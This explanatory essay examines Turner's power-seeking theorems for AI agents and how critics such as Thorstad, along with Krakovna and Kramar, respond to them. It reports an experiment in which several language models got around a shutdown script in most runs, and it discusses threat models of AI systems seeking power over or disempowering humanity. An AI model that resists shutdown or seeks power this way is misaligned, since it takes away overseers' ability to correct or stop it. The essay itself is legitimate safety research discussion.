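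A machine that always takes the cherry, regardless of its utility function, doesn't have this property. No rearrangement of utilities can change its choice, so it doesn't matter that there are more of the other fruits. The theorem therefore requires a procedure whose input can redirect its choice, and a larger set of outcomes to redirect it to. Maximizing expected utility is one way to meet the first requirement. Turner also gives the example of an agent that picks the plan whose expected utility is closest to a randomly generated number.

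The fruit example still lets every outcome have its own utility. Realistic objectives more often depend on features of a state, such as the number of coins an agent holds, so any two states with the same features get the same score. Turner extended the argument to such objectives in early 2022. The rearrangement then applies to the weights on the features, so the argument requires the environment to have a symmetry among features, not just among states.

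For example, an agent can stay in a room and keep a key, or leave and get either a coin or a gem. Its objective gives each item a weight. If the key has the highest weight, swapping its weight with that of the coin or the gem makes leaving optimal. So for any three different weights, leaving is optimal in two thirds of the ways to assign them to the items.

Now suppose the objective counts only coins. Staying gives the agent one coin, and leaving gives it access to a thousand rooms with no coins in them. All thousand rooms have the same value under this objective, so the number of rooms doesn't affect the agent's choice. It stays if it values coins positively and leaves if it values them negatively.

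## What do the theorems show about AI systems that are trained?

To train an AI system, a developer chooses one reward function, runs a training process and gets one policy. The theorems instead count across every rearrangement of a reward function, and in their original form they assume an optimal policy. Critics have questioned each step in the argument from this count to trained systems, and Turner now rejects part of the reasoning that first connected the two.

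### Designers don't choose at random

When a single state held all the reward, blue was better than red in two of the three arrangements, with every arrangement counted equally. But if designers put that reward on r nine times out of ten, red will be the better action at least nine times out of ten. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. Their discussion adds that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They respond, without proof, that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't make harmful power-seeking optimal.

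The philosopher David Thorstad has written the most detailed criticism of the theorems. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that a result that assumes almost nothing about designers shows at most that they need to use some judgment. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) illustrates the problem with a person who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign those values to the four outcomes, and a harmful act gets the highest value in 18 of them. Yet nobody would infer that the person is likely to harm her, or is lucky not to want to, because people don't acquire their values by having them assigned at random.

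Thorstad thinks the same holds for an agent that prefers shutting down to disempowering humanity, provided it has some capacity for moral learning and reasonable training data. As evidence that AI systems can grasp such reasons, he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about how a far more capable system would act, but it does suggest that developers no longer have to spell out every moral constraint in a formula.

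Turner's partial answer concerns simple goals. Any program that computes a reward function under which shutting down is optimal can be changed to make staying active optimal, by adding an instruction that swaps the relevant states' rewards. If the instruction takes 10 bits, and each extra bit halves a program's prior probability, the new program is 1/1,024 as probable as the original. A preference for simplicity therefore can't rule out power-seeking goals. Turner considers this lower bound very loose, since many other programs also produce such goals, but he accepts that designers are probably far more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others.

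### Environments without the symmetry

Turner wrote in 2021 that most environments people think about seem to have the symmetries the theorems require. A commenter on the Alignment Forum found little support for this in the paper and disputed its example of a robot in a room with a vase. The commenter argued that a robot whose goal has nothing to do with the vase has no reason to protect it. They added that swapping the labels "intact" and "broken" turns every goal that favours keeping the vase into one that favours breaking it, so neither kind should outnumber the other.

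Turner answered that the exchange ignores what the robot can do next. The robot can break an intact vase later but can't restore a broken one. He also narrowed his claim to whether the robot breaks the vase immediately.

A small example shows how both of them can be right. Suppose the robot either breaks the vase or leaves it intact as it steps into the near half of a room. It can then stay or move to the far half, and it can break an intact vase at any later step. There are four possible final states, since the robot can end up in either half with the vase intact or broken. With continuous IID reward and γ close to 1, it heads for whichever state has the highest reward.

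If either intact state is best, the robot has to spare the vase on its first step. If the near state with a broken vase is best, it breaks the vase at once. If the far state with a broken vase is best, it can break the vase on either step, and each choice is optimal half the time. Sparing the vase at first is therefore optimal with probability about 5/8, but the robot ends up with a broken vase half the time.

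In the commenter's other counterexample, an agent can stay in any of five positions or move to the next, but it can't go back. The last position represents shutdown. A farsighted agent keeps more POWER by staying put, because moving on gives up a position. But under IID reward, moving on from the first position is optimal for four fifths of reward functions, since four of the five positions lie ahead. At the fourth position, staying and shutting down are each optimal for half of reward functions.

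Turner replied that the theorem still correctly describes where the car ends up, which for most reward functions is somewhere other than the last position. The theorem doesn't determine the car's next move because staying and moving on lead to overlapping sets of outcomes. He agreed that the paper needed to explain this condition better.

The theorem is harder to apply when the environment is random. If one of Pac-Man's ghosts moves at random, dying now always leads to the same final screen, but a player who survives can't be sure of reaching any particular screen. Relabelling states never turns a certain outcome into a mixture of several, so the commenter concluded that the theorem doesn't apply to this version of the game. Turner and colleagues leave outcomes that are only "almost similar" to future work. They expect exact symmetries mainly in regular environments, such as a building with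 three similar rooms, where changing the room number maps the outcomes in one room to those in another.

Even where the symmetry exists, it may depend on how the modeller defines the states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states and the agent could stay in any of ten states outside it, a farsighted agent with IID reward enters Dreamland for 90% of reward functions.

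Thorstad sees a dilemma. If the prediction is right, developers can easily fix the problem by giving their agents a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would value all of Dreamland's states about equally, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour, and it's unclear why shutdown should be unlikely just because it is one state. When Dreamland's 90 states all have the same reward, the fraction of reward functions that favour Dreamland falls to 1/11.

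Turner's extension to objectives based on features supports the second answer. Dreamland is then like the thousand rooms without coins, which add nothing if the agent cares only about coins. But to apply the extension to a real system, someone has to show which features its objective depends on and that the environment is symmetric with respect to those features.

### Policies that aren't optimal

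An agent that hasn't discovered all its options can have the opposite tendency to an optimal agent. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with astronomically many actions. After the agent goes left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. After it goes right, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth.

With IID reward and no discounting, an optimal agent goes right for three fifths of reward functions. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so it knows of only two final states on the left and one on the right, and goes left for two thirds of reward functions. The paper therefore defines a version of POWER that depends on the policies an agent knows how to find. With uniform rewards, the agent's POWER at the start is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 once it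 knows three final states, and 5/6 once it knows all five.

Turner later raised a more basic objection. In the theorems, the reward function is the agent's goal. In training, reward is a signal that changes a neural network, and the network need not come to value reward or even represent it. Turner makes this argument in an essay titled "Reward is not the optimization target". He compares reward to a learning rate set separately for each piece of training data, because it affects how strongly each experience changes the network. A robot rewarded for fetching coffee might come to care about coffee, pleasing people, or nothing in particular.

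Turner had related doubts before the paper appeared at NeurIPS. On the AXRP podcast in 2021, he called objective maximization an unnatural frame for getting the properties people want from an advanced AI system, and cited his paper as part of the reason.

Turner's 2021 post on the orbit results now opens with a warning that it treats reward functions as specifying goals, which he calls a misconception. In a second notice, he writes that as of 2024 he no longer endorses the post. He stands by its technical explanations but thinks its speculation was wrong, for instance about the prevalence of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system conceals its real aims. He remains proud of the paper but says he has added disclaimers to an updated version of it too. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, from March 2024, he wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking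 theorems" because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers.

Turner thinks *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, his paper with Tadepalli, makes this mistake less badly and has some chance of applying to realistic agents. He and Tadepalli point out there that trained agents don't have to be even approximately optimal for their reward. Their argument can treat the whole training process as the decision procedure and the reward function as its input. The process can be retargetable even if the trained agent never thinks about reward, as long as training with a different reward function would have produced different behaviour.

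On this reading, the theorem compares many possible training runs. It doesn't predict what one agent will do after training, because by then nobody is changing the reward function. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would give advanced agents different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Thorstad objects that this speculation goes well beyond what they proved.

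He also argues that such models make agents clever enough to disempower humanity but too simple to represent the reasons against doing so. This criticism applies less to the retargetability theorem than to the original ones, because it doesn't specify how an agent reasons. However, if training reliably produced agents that respected those reasons under every reward function, it would no longer be retargetable toward disempowerment, just as the machine that always takes the cherry can't be retargeted toward anything else.

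### Goals that training leaves open

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar offered a defence in 2023. They consider all the goals compatible with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of them. The agent then enters a new situation in which it can shut down or avoid shutdown.

For example, suppose that during training the agent never reached its off state or any of ten rooms where it could stay. Rearranging the rewards of those eleven places wouldn't change its training, so every arrangement fits the training data equally well. If the eleven rewards all differ, a farsighted agent prefers the off state in only one eleventh of the arrangements. This partly answers the objection about designers, since choosing the training rewards carefully doesn't determine the rewards of places the agent never reached in training.

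The argument is still incomplete, because the number of compatible goals doesn't determine their probabilities. Real training processes favour some ways of generalizing over others. For example, an agent that learned to follow instructions in training might also follow an instruction to shut down in an unfamiliar room. The example would also change if training included shutdowns, because rearranging the off state's reward could then conflict with what the agent had learned.

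*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment that tested directly whether models would allow shutdown, without varying the goal. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that this instruction overrode all others, its rate also fell to 2%.

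In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. The wording of an instruction can therefore affect whether trained models resist shutdown. But the models all had the same task, so the experiments don't measure what share of goals leads to resistance, which is what the theorems describe.

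*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three settings in which researchers have proved or measured power-seeking: optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions, learned goals under assumptions like Krakovna and Kramar's, and reinforcement learning in small grid environments. According to the paper, it is still an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

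### Power over other people

An agent's POWER can rise without anyone else losing any. A person who learns a language can achieve more goals, and so can the people they talk to. Turner and colleagues leave open whether an agent that seeks POWER tends to take power from others, and under what conditions.

A 2021 project that Turner supervised began to address this question. Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* defines a player's POWER as the best reward the player could expect, averaged over the player's possible goals, if everyone else kept their present strategies. It then proves that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the players' POWER adds up to at least that total. The sum equals the total exactly when each player's strategy is already a best response to the others', which is called a Nash equilibrium.

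In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin. The first wins a point from the second if the faces match and loses a point if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player wins every round and has a POWER of 1. The second player also has a POWER of 1, because it could win every round by switching to tails. If both choose at random with equal odds, neither can do better than break even on average, and each has a POWER of 0. As the players improve, they leave each other fewer mistakes to exploit.

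Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, commented that this seemed to formalize something fairly obvious, though he liked it more after working through the proof. Turner replied that he had first expected total POWER in such games to be constant however well people played, and that the theorem had proved him wrong.

The result covers players whose interests are completely opposed. Stavrianos suspected that when players have identical rewards, they can all reach their maximum POWER at once. People and AI systems would usually fall between these extremes, a case he left to later work. The theorem also describes a single round of simultaneous choices, whereas an agent accumulates resources over many steps.

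Thorstad argues that even if agents do seek POWER, the theorems don't show that AI systems would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. A prediction of catastrophe would need to establish this. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, because they also care about other people and the law. An agent can also seek POWER in Turner's sense to benefit humanity or save the whales. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

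How much power is available may matter as well. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, replaces Turner's endless sequences of rewarded states with finite decision trees, in which an agent can have any utility function over the final outcomes. Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence in this setting and concludes that results about it are more likely to predict what future AI agents do if those agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.
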